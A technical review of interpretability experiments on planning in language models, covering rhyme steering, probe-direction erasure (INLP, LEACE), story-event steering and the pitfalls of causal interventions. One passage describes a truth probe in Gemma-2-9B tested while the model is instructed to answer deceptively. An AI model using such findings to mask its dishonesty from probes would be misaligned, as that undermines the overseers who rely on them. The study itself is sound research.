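Maar and colleagues wanted a method simple enough to use on many models. They tested 23, from four families, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Instead of searching for features, they steered with differences between average activations, as Ma and Rui later did. To steer from rhyme A to rhyme B, they computed

v = 1.5 × (average h over lines ending in B − average h over lines ending in A)

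at one layer and one token, either the last word of the first line or the newline. Each average covers 85 lines, so most of what is peculiar to a single line cancels out. During generation, they added v at that one token and left every other position alone. They chose the layer and position with the largest effect, then tested the vector on 20 new first lines with 50 samples each.

In most models, steered lines took the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines rhymed. Steering on the last word worked in every model, while steering on the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. In one example, steering also changed the words before the rhyme. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma-2-9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering, and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards the rhyme in "light".

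To measure whether the wording of a line leads to its rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of a finished couplet and the last word of the second, then had a model supply the missing word. For example, the model might see only "And stood for years, enduring every", which originally ended in "trick", and have no earlier line to rhyme with. If it chooses "trick" or a word that rhymes with it more often than it does after lines written for other rhymes, the wording itself must favour that sound.

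All 23 models did better than chance on this test. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to their own. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning occurs in models with 1 billion or more parameters.

A weakness of the test is that rhymes and subjects may be related. First lines ending in "light" or "night" are probably about the sky more often than lines ending in "boat". If the second line continues the subject, "night" would be a likely last word even if the model had not prepared for the rhyme. Averaging does not remove this difference from the steering vector, because the lines within a rhyme family share it. Using first lines with the same subject but different rhymes would show how much the difference matters.

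Maar and colleagues also tried to steer towards a particular word. They had Claude write first lines that strongly suggested either "night" or "light" as the next rhyme, and used these lines to make a vector for steering the newline after "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight". The probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. Since the two words rhyme, the vector must have carried more than a sound. The additional information may have been only a subject, because a first line that suggests "night" is likely to be about darkness.

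### From answers to articles and verbs

The same method works on short answers. Maar and colleagues wrote questions whose answers were nouns with an article, such as "an elephant" or "a whale", and at the end of the question they steered the model from one noun to the other. In all 23 models, the articles shifted towards the ones that fit the new noun. Steering towards "whale", for example, made "a" more common and "an" rarer.

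This does not quite show that the model chose the article because of the noun. All the questions about elephants lead to "an" as well as to "elephant". If the model already represents the coming article at the end of the question, the average difference also includes that representation, and adding the difference could change the article directly. Hanna and Ameisen's control, which holds all other features fixed, addresses a similar problem, but steering with a whole vector has no equivalent control.

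A smaller experiment on verbs partly answers this question. In one prompt, there were 7 keys, 4 were lost, and Gemma-3-27B had to write how many were left. Steering towards the answer "1" made it write "is" instead of "are" in 93% of samples and "1" instead of "3" in 58%. Steering worked unusually well on this prompt; on average, it changed "3" to "1" only 9% of the time. When Maar and colleagues added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the wrong verb alone cannot explain the wrong number.

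That control was necessary because the verb influences the number in some models. Hanna and Ameisen found that when they gave the largest Qwen3 models "is" where "are" was correct, the models tended to answer "1". In Gemma-3-27B, the steering vector must have contained information about the answer itself. It could also have contained separate information about the verb, so the experiment does not prove that the model derived the verb from the planned number.

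### Attention to the rhyme

Maar and colleagues traced how a rhyme stored in Gemma-2-9B changes an earlier word in the line. After "And stood for years, enduring", the model normally continues with "every trick". When they steered its activations at the newline towards the rhyme sound of "rain", it preferred "sun and rain", so "sun" replaced "every" two words before the rhyme.

They then ran the model without steering, but replaced the outputs of two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, with those from the steered run. In the four couplets they examined, this recovered between 59% and 93% of steering's effect on the choice between the two continuations, measured by the difference between the logits of their first tokens. Throughout the second line, the two heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the newline, but they make a significant difference only at certain positions,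 usually towards the end.

This is backward planning in a fairly strict sense, because the altered word starts a phrase that ends in the new rhyme. But Maar and colleagues looked specifically at positions where steering had a large effect, and four couplets are too few to show how often such positions occur.

In a further experiment, Maar and colleagues blocked Gemma-3-27B's attention to the last word of the first line, to the newline, or to both. The model rhymed badly with both blocked, but with only one blocked it still rhymed well and its wording still led towards the rhyme. It did best on the wording test when it could attend to both. The model can therefore rhyme and lead up to the rhyme without attending to the newline, perhaps by using the last word instead.

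### Planning in code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, use a third definition, which applies to any task and any distance. They look for a feature that promotes a particular later token, then subtract that feature from the activations at an earlier position and let the model continue. They count the model as planning if the subtraction changes the next token, changes at least one token between that one and the target, and removes the target from the output. If the feature matters only just before the target, they count the model as improvising.

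Given the line about the carrot, Gemma-2-2B continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met the definition anywhere in the line. Features that promote "habit" had an effect only at the last step, where they combined cues about sound with cues about compulsion, such as "had to grab". The small model seems to have improvised a rhyme that Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently planned in advance.

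Nainani and colleagues also examined 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B had solved. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, but could not classify the other 36. In one task, the model sorted pairs by their second element with the expression "key=lambda x: x[1]". A feature for "1" was already active while the model was predicting the comma before this expression. When they suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests. The comma is useful only if something follows it, so this is a plausible case of backward planning in code.

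The base model, without instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one failure, it had features for two competing continuations of a formula, and suppressing the wrong one produced the correct program. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans and does not create planning from scratch. The planning tasks may also just be harder.

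A feature can meet the definition of a plan even when it cannot be one. In a task about the formula for tetrahedral numbers, n(n+1)(n+2)/6, the earliest feature to qualify as a plan for the "2" was in the first layer at the word "find" in the instructions. "Find" comes before the words that name the tetrahedral number, so the activation there cannot depend on them. Subtracting the feature changed the program, but it cannot have done so by removing a plan for this formula.

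The criteria allow such errors because they require only that the intermediate tokens change. When an intervention changes the next token, the rest of the text often changes too, and a specific later token may easily disappear. Nainani and colleagues exclude outputs that turn into nonsense, but a sensible program that takes a different approach would still meet the criteria.

### Why the studies disagree

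Maar and colleagues find backward planning in couplets written by models with as few as 1 billion parameters, while Hanna and Ameisen find little of it in models with up to 14 billion. The choice of models cannot fully explain this difference, since both studies include Qwen3. Both groups also find that the rhyme is available at the end of the first line and that changing it there changes the last word of the couplet. They disagree on how the words in between must be affected to count as backward planning.

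| Study | What counts as shaping the path | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | With steering on, the new wording leads to the new rhyme more often than the original wording does | No clear difference in couplets |
| Maar and colleagues | With the first line removed, the wording leads to its rhyme more often than chance | Yes, in all 23 models |
| Nainani and colleagues | Suppressing a feature changes the next token and a later one, and the target disappears | No in one couplet, yes in 13 of 60 programming tasks |

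Maar and colleagues remove every other source of the rhyme, so they can detect even a slight preference in the wording, and they count any rate above chance as success. Hanna and Ameisen leave the first line in place and keep steering, so the model has a strong signal about the rhyme with either wording, and the new wording has to add to that signal.

Comparing how often the new rhyme follows each wording might not reveal backward planning even if it occurs. Suppose steering works in 40 of 100 couplets, and in those it is strong enough to produce the new rhyme after either wording. In the other 60 it fails, so the model neither prepares for the new rhyme nor writes it. The new rhyme then appears 40% of the time with both wordings, although in the 40 couplets the new wording might have led to it without steering. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features also misses some of them,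 so some features of the original rhyme may have remained active and influenced the wording.

Their null result is therefore weaker evidence against backward planning than it first appears. The positive result from Maar and colleagues does not require a plan for the whole line. A model that retrieves the rhyme near the end and writes "sun and" to get to "rain" would pass their test, because they remove only the last word. Hanna and Ameisen would call this local planning, and they found signs of it too. The two heads in Gemma-2-9B are also consistent with local planning, since they matter mostly late in the line.

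Nainani and colleagues instead require a feature that represents one particular word. A model that prepares for a sound and picks the word only at the end of the line would not meet their definition, even if the sound strongly influenced the line. Their negative result also comes from a single couplet, so it is weak evidence of how often small models prepare for a rhyme.

Running the test from Maar and colleagues on the steered lines from Hanna and Ameisen would show how much of the disagreement comes from the test. Cutting the lines earlier would show how early the model starts preparing for the rhyme. If the first half of a second line, without the first line, already made the right rhyme more likely, and the line's subject matter could not explain this, the model would have begun preparing well before the closing phrase.

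## Erasing or adding the direction a probe has found

A newline patch in Gemma-3-27B replaces all 5,376 entries of the activation vector, while a linear probe that tells two rhymes apart depends on a single direction. The rest of the vector may carry the poem's subject or rhythm, and replacing that information could be what changes the second line. To test only the information a probe has found, an experimenter has to change the activation only along the probe's direction.

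Researchers can test whether a model uses the direction a probe has found. They either erase the direction and check whether the model does worse, or add it and check whether the output changes to match. The two tests can give different results for the same direction.

### Removing one direction

Let d be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and let m be the average activation over many texts. Erasure replaces h with

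h' = h − ((h − m)·d) d

The number (h − m)·d measures how far the activation h lies from the average m along d. Subtracting that amount along d gives every activation the average value in that direction, so the probe produces the same score for every text. Setting the value to zero would also make the score the same for every text, but zero may be far from any value the model normally produces.

Suppose that activations have only two entries and that the next paragraph is about topic A or topic B equally often. The average activation is (6, 7) before topic A and (−4, −3) before topic B, so m = (1, 2). The probe has found the direction d = (0.6, 0.8). For the average activation before topic A,

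(h − m)·d = 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7

h' = (6, 7) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 1.4)

The same calculation for topic B gives (0.2, 2.6). The probe's score h'·d is now 2.2 for both topics, so this probe can no longer distinguish them. But the two averages still differ by 1.6 in the first entry and 1.2 in the second. If individual activations stay close to their averages, a newly trained probe could use that difference to predict the topic almost as well as before. So removing a probe's direction once doesn't necessarily remove the information the probe used.

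Erasure also needs a control for general damage. The usual control erases a random direction, but this often changes the activation too little. In a space of 5,376 dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for only 1/5,376 of the squared distance between h and m, and a probe's direction may account for far more. A stricter control moves the activation in a random direction by the same distance that erasing the probe's direction moves it (7 in the example).

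### Erasing grammar from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, made erasure a general test of whether a model uses what a probe can decode. They studied BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. To remove leftover differences, they trained a linear probe, projected out the directions it used, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until a probe was at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the erased activations.

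The control removed equally many random directions. All figures in the table are percentages except the number of directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy, intact | After random removal | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
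| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |

A probe could accurately decode both part of speech and where phrases start, but only part of speech mattered for predicting words. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing a property harmed word prediction.

The last row is weak evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations, although Elazar and colleagues count them among the properties it uses. BERT's vectors have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions destroys nearly everything in them, and removing as many random directions did only five points less damage. In another control, they gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its final step. This fully restored word accuracy for part of speech but brought it to only 74% for grammatical relations,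 so the erasure had removed other information too.

In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, which is why its accuracy was so high. When the word was hidden, which is closer to writing new text, erasing part of speech reduced accuracy from 57% to 33%, while random removal left it at 55%. Erasing information about where phrases start left accuracy slightly lower than random removal did (56.9% against 57.5%), so the finding that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries depends partly on the task.

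The average also concealed large differences between kinds of words. With the word hidden, accuracy on determiners such as "a" and "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. Erasing a plan might likewise change a few words in a paragraph completely and leave most unchanged, which an average over all words could fail to show.

Later layers can also restore what an experimenter has erased. When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information after one of BERT's first seven layers, with the word visible, new probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The same could easily happen to a rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, attention heads near layer 30 copy the rhyme to the newline, so erasing it from the newline at layer 20 would be too early to remove what those heads copy.

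### Erasing as little as possible

*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact condition for complete linear erasure. No linear probe can do better than ignoring the activations if and only if the average activation is the same for every label:

E[h' | topic A] = E[h' | topic B]

The example above did not meet this condition, because the two averages still differed after the probe's direction was erased. A trained probe does not have to point along the difference between the averages, because its direction also depends on how the entries vary together. The method, also called LEACE, computes the smallest change to the activations that makes the averages equal. With two topics, it removes at most one direction.

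Removing fewer dimensions affects the conclusions. To erase part of speech from one layer of BERT, the iterative method removed 360 dimensions and still left some information behind, while LEACE removed 17. The iterative method did the most damage at layer 6, and LEACE did the most at layer 11. Someone who had used only the iterative method would have concluded that BERT uses part-of-speech information in the wrong part of the network.

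LEACE also changes the activations little enough that it can be applied at every layer, which addresses the problem of later layers restoring the information. The procedure fits an eraser to the first layer, runs the erased activations through the next layer, fits another eraser there, and so on. In Llama 7B, an older model from Meta, erasing part of speech at every layer raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing random directions had no measurable effect. A less precise eraser raised the error to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. That eraser also removed other useful information, so its result would have overstated the importance of part of speech.

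Part of speech affects nearly every word, so these results do not show that the method would work as well on something as specific as the topic of the next paragraph. *LEACE* calls for experiments on much narrower properties.

### What it means if erasure changes nothing

If a model still writes the same paragraph after an experimenter erases a topic probe's direction at a newline, the first thing to check is whether the topic information is gone. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) compares erasure with a soft filter, which shrinks certain directions without deleting them. A new probe can compensate for the shrinking with larger weights, and in that study new probes did exactly as well after filtering as before, with a balanced accuracy of 0.893. The check therefore requires a new probe trained on the edited activations, because the original probe may fail even when the information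 is still there.

Even if every linear probe fails, the vector may still encode the topic nonlinearly. In the earlier example of a newline vector with two entries of +1 or −1, the topic depended only on whether the entries were equal. The average vector is (0, 0) for both topics, so LEACE would leave the vector unchanged. The erasure experiment would then show no effect, even if the paragraph's topic depended entirely on this vector.

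A similar problem arises when a direction means different things in different texts. Suppose one entry is high before topic A in essays and low before topic A in stories. Over all documents, the entry's average is the same for both topics, so linear erasure again does nothing. A model that also represents whether the text is an essay or a story can still use the entry. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes erasing a property overall from erasing it within each group of cases.

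Nonlinear erasure would address both examples, but the methods are less mature. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), linear methods come with proofs but leave some information behind, while nonlinear methods remove more in practice but usually cannot guarantee that the information is gone. The paper proposes a nonlinear method with guarantees under stated conditions. Nonlinear erasure can also remove more than intended. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), the loss of other useful information depended on the model that produced the activations, and was mild for one DeepSeek model. *LEACE* conjectures that no method can hide a property from every possible nonlinear decoder without doing other damage, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

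Researchers have often found that networks encode properties linearly, which gives some reason to expect linear erasure to remove most of the relevant information. But those findings concern other properties, and the topic of the paragraph a model will write next could be an exception.

The model may also take the topic from the prompt, which erasure at the newline leaves intact. A null result is most useful when newly trained probes, including nonlinear ones, can't recover the topic from the edited activations, and when the same procedure changes the output at a position known to matter, such as the last word of a couplet's first line. It then supports the fairly narrow conclusion that the model can write the text without the copy of the topic at the newline.

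### The features in a probe's direction

*Decodability is Not Causality* investigates which parts of a probe's direction are responsible when erasing that direction changes the output. Its probe, in Gemma-2-9B, predicts whether a factual statement is true. The model reads a statement and an instruction to answer deceptively, then writes "True" or "False" as its next token. Although this is not a planning probe, the experiment is useful here because it measures how far a probe's weights can mislead someone looking for the features a model uses.

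The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation down into features in much the same way as a transcoder. It approximates the activation at layer 20 as a sum over 16,384 features, few of which are active at once:

h ≈ Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i in the current text and dᵢ is its direction. The probe's score w·h is roughly the sum of fᵢ (w·dᵢ), so w·dᵢ measures how strongly the probe responds to feature i. The researchers ranked all features by the size of w·dᵢ, and again by how much a small change in each feature would affect the difference between the logits of "True" and "False".

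The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 12 of their top 100. This overlap is far more than chance would produce, but most of the features the probe weights heavily are not the ones the answer is most sensitive to.

The researchers then removed sets of features and counted how often the model's answer changed. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features. This comparison overstates the difference because the 27% comes from removing a set of 54 features. With 16 features in each set, removing those that ranked high on both lists changed 12% of answers, compared with 6% for the features best aligned with the probe and just under 1% for random ones. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so its output had not broken down.

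One reason for the gap is that w·dᵢ doesn't depend on how active a feature is. A feature can point in almost the same direction as the probe but rarely be active in the texts studied. When the researchers instead chose 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score, which also depends on fᵢ, removing them changed 17.6% of answers, more than removing the shared features did.

Despite the paper's title, the direction this probe found does affect the model's behaviour. Erasing the whole direction changed 18% of answers. The attempt to identify the important features from the probe's weights alone failed. The direction also doesn't simply control whether the model answers honestly. In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

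The largest weights in a planning probe are therefore a poor guide to what to edit. A probe for the next paragraph's topic might give most weight to features of the current paragraph that happen to predict that topic. Removing those features could have little effect on what the model writes next, even if a feature with a smaller weight determines its topic.

### Adding works where erasing does not

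In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) tried both steering and erasure with a direction that separates activations for Chinese text from those for English text. He found it with principal component analysis, which identifies the directions along which data vary most, and erased it with the formula given above.

In Qwen 3.5-2B, a small open model from Alibaba, 89% of the characters were Chinese when nobody intervened. Adding the direction for English at layer 18 reduced this to 0.3%. Erasing the direction in early or middle layers left it near 89%. Erasure had a large effect only at the end of the network, reducing the share to 18% at the last layer, where the activation feeds directly into the choice of the next token.

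In the reverse case, from English to Chinese, adding the vector at layer 18 made 99% of characters Chinese, while a random vector of the same length produced 3%. The steering result is therefore not due to general disruption. In most layers, the direction could control the language even though the model did not need it. The prompt still shows which language to use, and other directions may carry the same information, so the model can compensate when one direction is erased but not when a large vector is added toward the other language. The same could be true of a topic direction at a newline.

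How well a direction steers also varies between models in a way that probe accuracy does not predict. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that represent categories, such as being part of France. They then tried to make a model continue "Paris is part of" with "Germany" by subtracting one direction and adding another. For animals and other organisms, they decoded the right category in 90% of cases in Llama 3.2 3B and 80% in Qwen3 14B, but steering succeeded in 65% of cases in the Llama model and only 12% in the Qwen model. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering succeeded in 56% of cases with the directions they had found and 0.14% with random directions of the same length.

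### Readable early in training

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) asked when during training a decodable direction starts to influence the output. Xun used six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each saved at eight points during training. The tasks were controlled questions about answer format, so they did not test planning either. At each point, Xun trained a probe for the answer, measured how well the model's own logits separated right from wrong answers, and added the probe's direction to the activations.

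By step 1,000, the earliest point in the study, the probes already had an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model. The models' own answers improved much later. In the largest model, the AUROC of the logits rose from 0.52, close to guessing, to 0.91 at the end of training. Adding the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step. It pushed the answer the wrong way in four of the other five and the right way in one.

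The paper's subtitle is "Internal Representations Become Readable Before They Become Causal", but the results barely support the claim that they become causal. The one positive effect, in the largest model at step 8,000, had disappeared by step 16,000. If none of the directions had any influence and the measurements varied as expected, about two of the 48 combinations would cross Xun's threshold by chance, one of them in the positive direction. Xun makes no claim about timing from this one result. The data show that a direction can be readable throughout training without becoming useful for steering the model.

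At step 1,000 the largest model could hardly answer the questions, so a probe that scored 0.99 that early was probably detecting some visible difference between the prompts. A text-only baseline would have tested this. We would not expect steering along such a direction to change the answer, which fits the results. Xun also points out that the measurements were less precise in larger models, so small effects there could have gone unnoticed.

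### Steering the next event in a story

Jung and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a test of planning in ordinary text. Their probes beat text-only predictors for the next event in a story but not for later ones. They then tested whether a direction from one of these probes could change what happens in a story.

The prompt was "Write a long story", so it gave no information about the plot. The 2,000 stories contained 23,355 main events, about 12 each. An event counted as social if it changed the relations between characters, for example through a quarrel or a reconciliation. Three people checked the events in 30 stories, and a majority accepted 92% of those the labelling model picked out.

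Jung and colleagues took the probe that predicts whether the next event will be social. They had rescaled every entry of the activations before training it, so they first converted its weights w back to the original scale:

v = (w / σ) / ‖w / σ‖

Here σ contains the standard deviation of each entry, and division is entry by entry. They then added ±k·s·v to the activation at the last token of the prompt and at every token of the story, where k is the strength and s is the standard deviation of normal activations along v, measured at the end of the first event.

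A pilot with 30 stories per condition tested two models. Gemma-4-31B had the most accurate probes, and OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had the largest advantage over text-only predictors. A repeat of the OLMo experiment used 100 stories per condition. The table gives the change in the average share of social events, in percentage points, compared with unsteered stories.

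| Strength k | OLMo, towards social | OLMo, away from social | Gemma, towards social | Gemma, away from social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.4 | +1.1 | −1.1 | −1.5 |
| 2 | +1.6 | −2.4 | +2.8 | −0.4 |
| 4 | +5.9 | −5.6 | +0.5 | +1.6 |
| 8 | +3.6 | −13.7 | −11.7 | −13.9 |
| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | −23.7 | −23.7 |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | −26.5 | −26.5 |

In OLMo, steering with the direction at strengths 16 and 32 could make social events either more or less common. At strength 16, stories averaged 4.6 social events when steered towards them, 1.4 when steered away and 3.6 without steering. Steering with a random direction of the same length lowered the share of social events by 6.6 points. Compared with this control, steering towards social events raised their share by 23.7 points and steering away lowered it by 17.8, so the two effects were closer in size than the comparison with unsteered stories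 suggests.

In Gemma, steering never worked in both directions. At strengths up to 4, it had no clear effect. At strength 8, steering in either direction made social events rarer, and the text degenerated in 22 of 30 stories steered towards social events and 29 of 30 steered away from them. At 16 and 32, every steered story degenerated and contained no recognisable events. Jung and colleagues scored such stories as having no social events, so the large negative numbers in the table reflect degenerated text. Gemma's probes were nonetheless the most accurate. The failure could be due to the model, the layer or how the researchers set the strength, and a comparison of two models cannot separate these causes.

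### What the change in OLMo can tell us

Steering OLMo also changed the shares of event types other than social events. At strength 16, steering towards social events reduced changes within characters by 7.0 points and changes in the outside world by 9.8 points, while steering away from social events increased changes within characters by 11.6 points. An event can have several labels, so an increase in one type does not force a decrease in another. The direction seems to affect the kind of story more broadly.

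Text quality also fell at the highest strength. Of 100 stories steered towards social events at strength 32, the labelling model flagged 8 for disruptive repetition and 5 as degenerate, and 7 contained no events. At strength 16, it flagged no stories as degenerate in this direction and 3 in the other. These flags detect only obvious failures. Nobody compared the quality of the remaining stories, so the experiment does not show whether stories with more social events were better or worse.

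Jung and colleagues say that the intervention does not establish that the direction has a causal role at a particular event boundary or when the model writes undisturbed. Steering can create an effect that the direction does not normally have, because it puts the model into states the model would never reach by itself.

The steering strengths make this a serious possibility. A strength of 16 moves the activation by 16 standard deviations, while normal activations rarely lie more than about three from the average. At strengths 1 and 2, within the normal range, steering had no clear effect in either direction. With 100 stories per condition, the experiment could have missed a change of a few points. Still, it offers no good evidence that ordinary variation along this direction determines what happens next.

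Steering every token raises a different problem. The unsteered stories were about 1,200 tokens long, so the intervention had many chances to affect the wording directly. If the direction makes words about talking, trusting or arguing slightly more likely at each step, social events will become more common without the model planning them. The result would then show only that the direction influences the story as it is written, not that the model stores the next event in advance and later carries it out.

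A better test would change the activation only at the end of an event and count only the event that follows. It could also use a natural value in place of an arbitrary strength, by taking the value along d from a donor story whose next event is social:

h' = h + ((h_donor − h)·d) d

This has the precision of erasure and also the main advantage of patching, because the inserted value occurs in real text. If the next event then became social more often than after an equally large change in a random direction, the probe would have found something the model uses at that point.

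## How interventions can give wrong answers

Swapping in a natural value along one direction, as suggested for story events, is less extreme than pushing an activation 16 standard deviations from its usual value, but it could still mislead an experimenter. The next event might stay the same even though the model uses the information (a false negative), or it might change through a pathway that has no effect when the model writes without intervention (a false positive).

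### Information the model can get elsewhere

The simplest false negative occurs when an experimenter removes one copy of the information and the model uses another. If the rhyme is removed at the newline, later words can still get it by attending to "fright" in the prompt. When Maar and colleagues blocked Gemma-3-27B's attention to either the newline or the last word of the first line, but not both, the model still rhymed well. Either test alone would have suggested that the blocked position didn't matter.

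### Later layers that compensate

Damage to one component can also change what later components do. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They then compared the layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred next token. The total effect is how much that logit changes after the replacement, when later layers can respond.

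When an attention layer in the middle of the network was removed, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the loss in the logit. Without those changes, the logit would have fallen by about the size of the layer's direct effect. Some of the compensation came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before, and the rest came from MLPs that normally subtract part of what earlier layers add. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

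Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same compensation for single attention heads on ordinary text. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, making the correct token more likely after the damage than before.

Part of it involves no reaction by any later component. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final vector by a number S that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so the new divisor S' is smaller and all the logits grow. For a head in the last layer of a model whose attention and MLP blocks run in parallel,

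change in logit = (S/S' − 1) · logit + (S/S') · change in direct effect

If the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it and S/S' is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the head's contribution appears about 40% smaller than it was. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

Both studies measured effects on the very next token, so we can't infer from them how much compensation to expect for a rhyme eight words later. Rushing and Nanda hypothesize that several heads may be able to perform the same task, and that a later one does so if the residual stream still indicates that the task is undone. They list evidence for and against this. If it is right, erasing a rhyme would leave the task undone and trigger compensation, while patching in a different rhyme would not, so erasure would produce more false negatives than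 patching.

### A signal spread over several places

An experimenter who tests components one at a time can miss a signal entirely, as with the five attention heads in Gemma-3-27B. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example from GPT-2 small. The prompt is a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store, followed by "John gave a bottle of milk to", and the model should continue with "Mary". To do this, it uses information about whether the repeated name, John, came first or second.

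Wu and colleagues looked for this information with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which swapping values between two runs changes the answer as predicted. In layer 8, swaps within any single attention head succeeded 0% of the time. Swaps across the two most important heads succeeded less than 20% of the time, and swaps in the combined output of all heads about 48%.

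Information can be spread over tokens in the same way. In the vision-language model that Gandikota and colleagues studied, patching the information from one word changed the answer about half as often as patching it from all earlier tokens. Wu and colleagues checked for this in GPT-2 by joining the vectors of 16 earlier tokens and searching for a single direction across all of them. Swaps succeeded only 3% of the time, so either the name information was not spread over those tokens or it was in a form this search could not find. A similar search over the last tokens of a story prompt could test whether a plan for the animal is spread over them.

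### Removing only part of the property

An erasure experiment can also fail because the erasure itself didn't work. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, propose two measures of how well an intervention works. *Completeness* is how fully it changes the property it targets, and *selectivity* is how well it leaves other properties unchanged. They estimate both with validation probes, which they train on different data than the probes that guide the intervention.

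Let d be the total variation distance between two sets of probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. It runs from 0 to 1. For a property with k possible values,

completeness of a swap = 1 − d(probe after, certainty of the new value)

completeness of a removal = 1 − k/(k − 1) · d(probe after, equal probabilities)

selectivity = 1 − d(other probe after, other probe before) / m

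where m is the largest change possible. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an intervention that does nothing scores badly despite its perfect selectivity.

Canby and colleagues compared six methods on BERT, which had to choose the verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". Each method was meant to alter how BERT represented the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", without affecting how it represented that of "keys". The table gives results for the last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength.

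| Method | How it works | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Swaps the value, using linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Swaps the value, using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Swaps the value, using a nonlinear probe | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Swaps the value, using a nonlinear probe | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removes the directions that linear probes use | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
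| RLACE | Removes a small subspace that carries the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Elazar and colleagues used INLP, an iterative method, for their erasure experiments. A completeness of 0.33 means that after the removal, the validation probe still gave one of the two labels, "singular" or "plural", a probability of about 83% on average. So even if BERT had kept choosing the right verb, that would have been weak evidence that it doesn't use the subject's number.

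AlterRep uses the same linear probes as INLP, so the probes can't explain the gap between the two methods. Canby and colleagues suspect that the problem is removal itself. A sentence with "boys" is a natural counterpart to one with "boy", but no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number. The validation probes were never trained on vectors with number removed, which may partly explain their confident answers. Removing a rhyme would raise the same problem, since every line ends in some sound.

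The three nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was in layers 10 to 12. The study covers one old model and two properties with two values each. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

### States the model never produces

Low selectivity leads to the opposite error, because the output may change for reasons unrelated to the target. The nonlinear methods reduced BERT's accuracy most at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where completeness was nearly perfect but selectivity had dropped further. An experimenter who looked only for the largest effect would have chosen a less reliable intervention. In an extreme case, the degenerate Gemma stories contained no social events because they contained no events of any kind.

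Controls such as Ma and Rui's vector of zeros test for general damage, which rarely produces one particular rhyme. But even a specific, correctly predicted effect can come from a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared natural activations with those altered by three common methods, including DAS and patching with average differences. All three methods produced vectors outside the distribution of natural activations.

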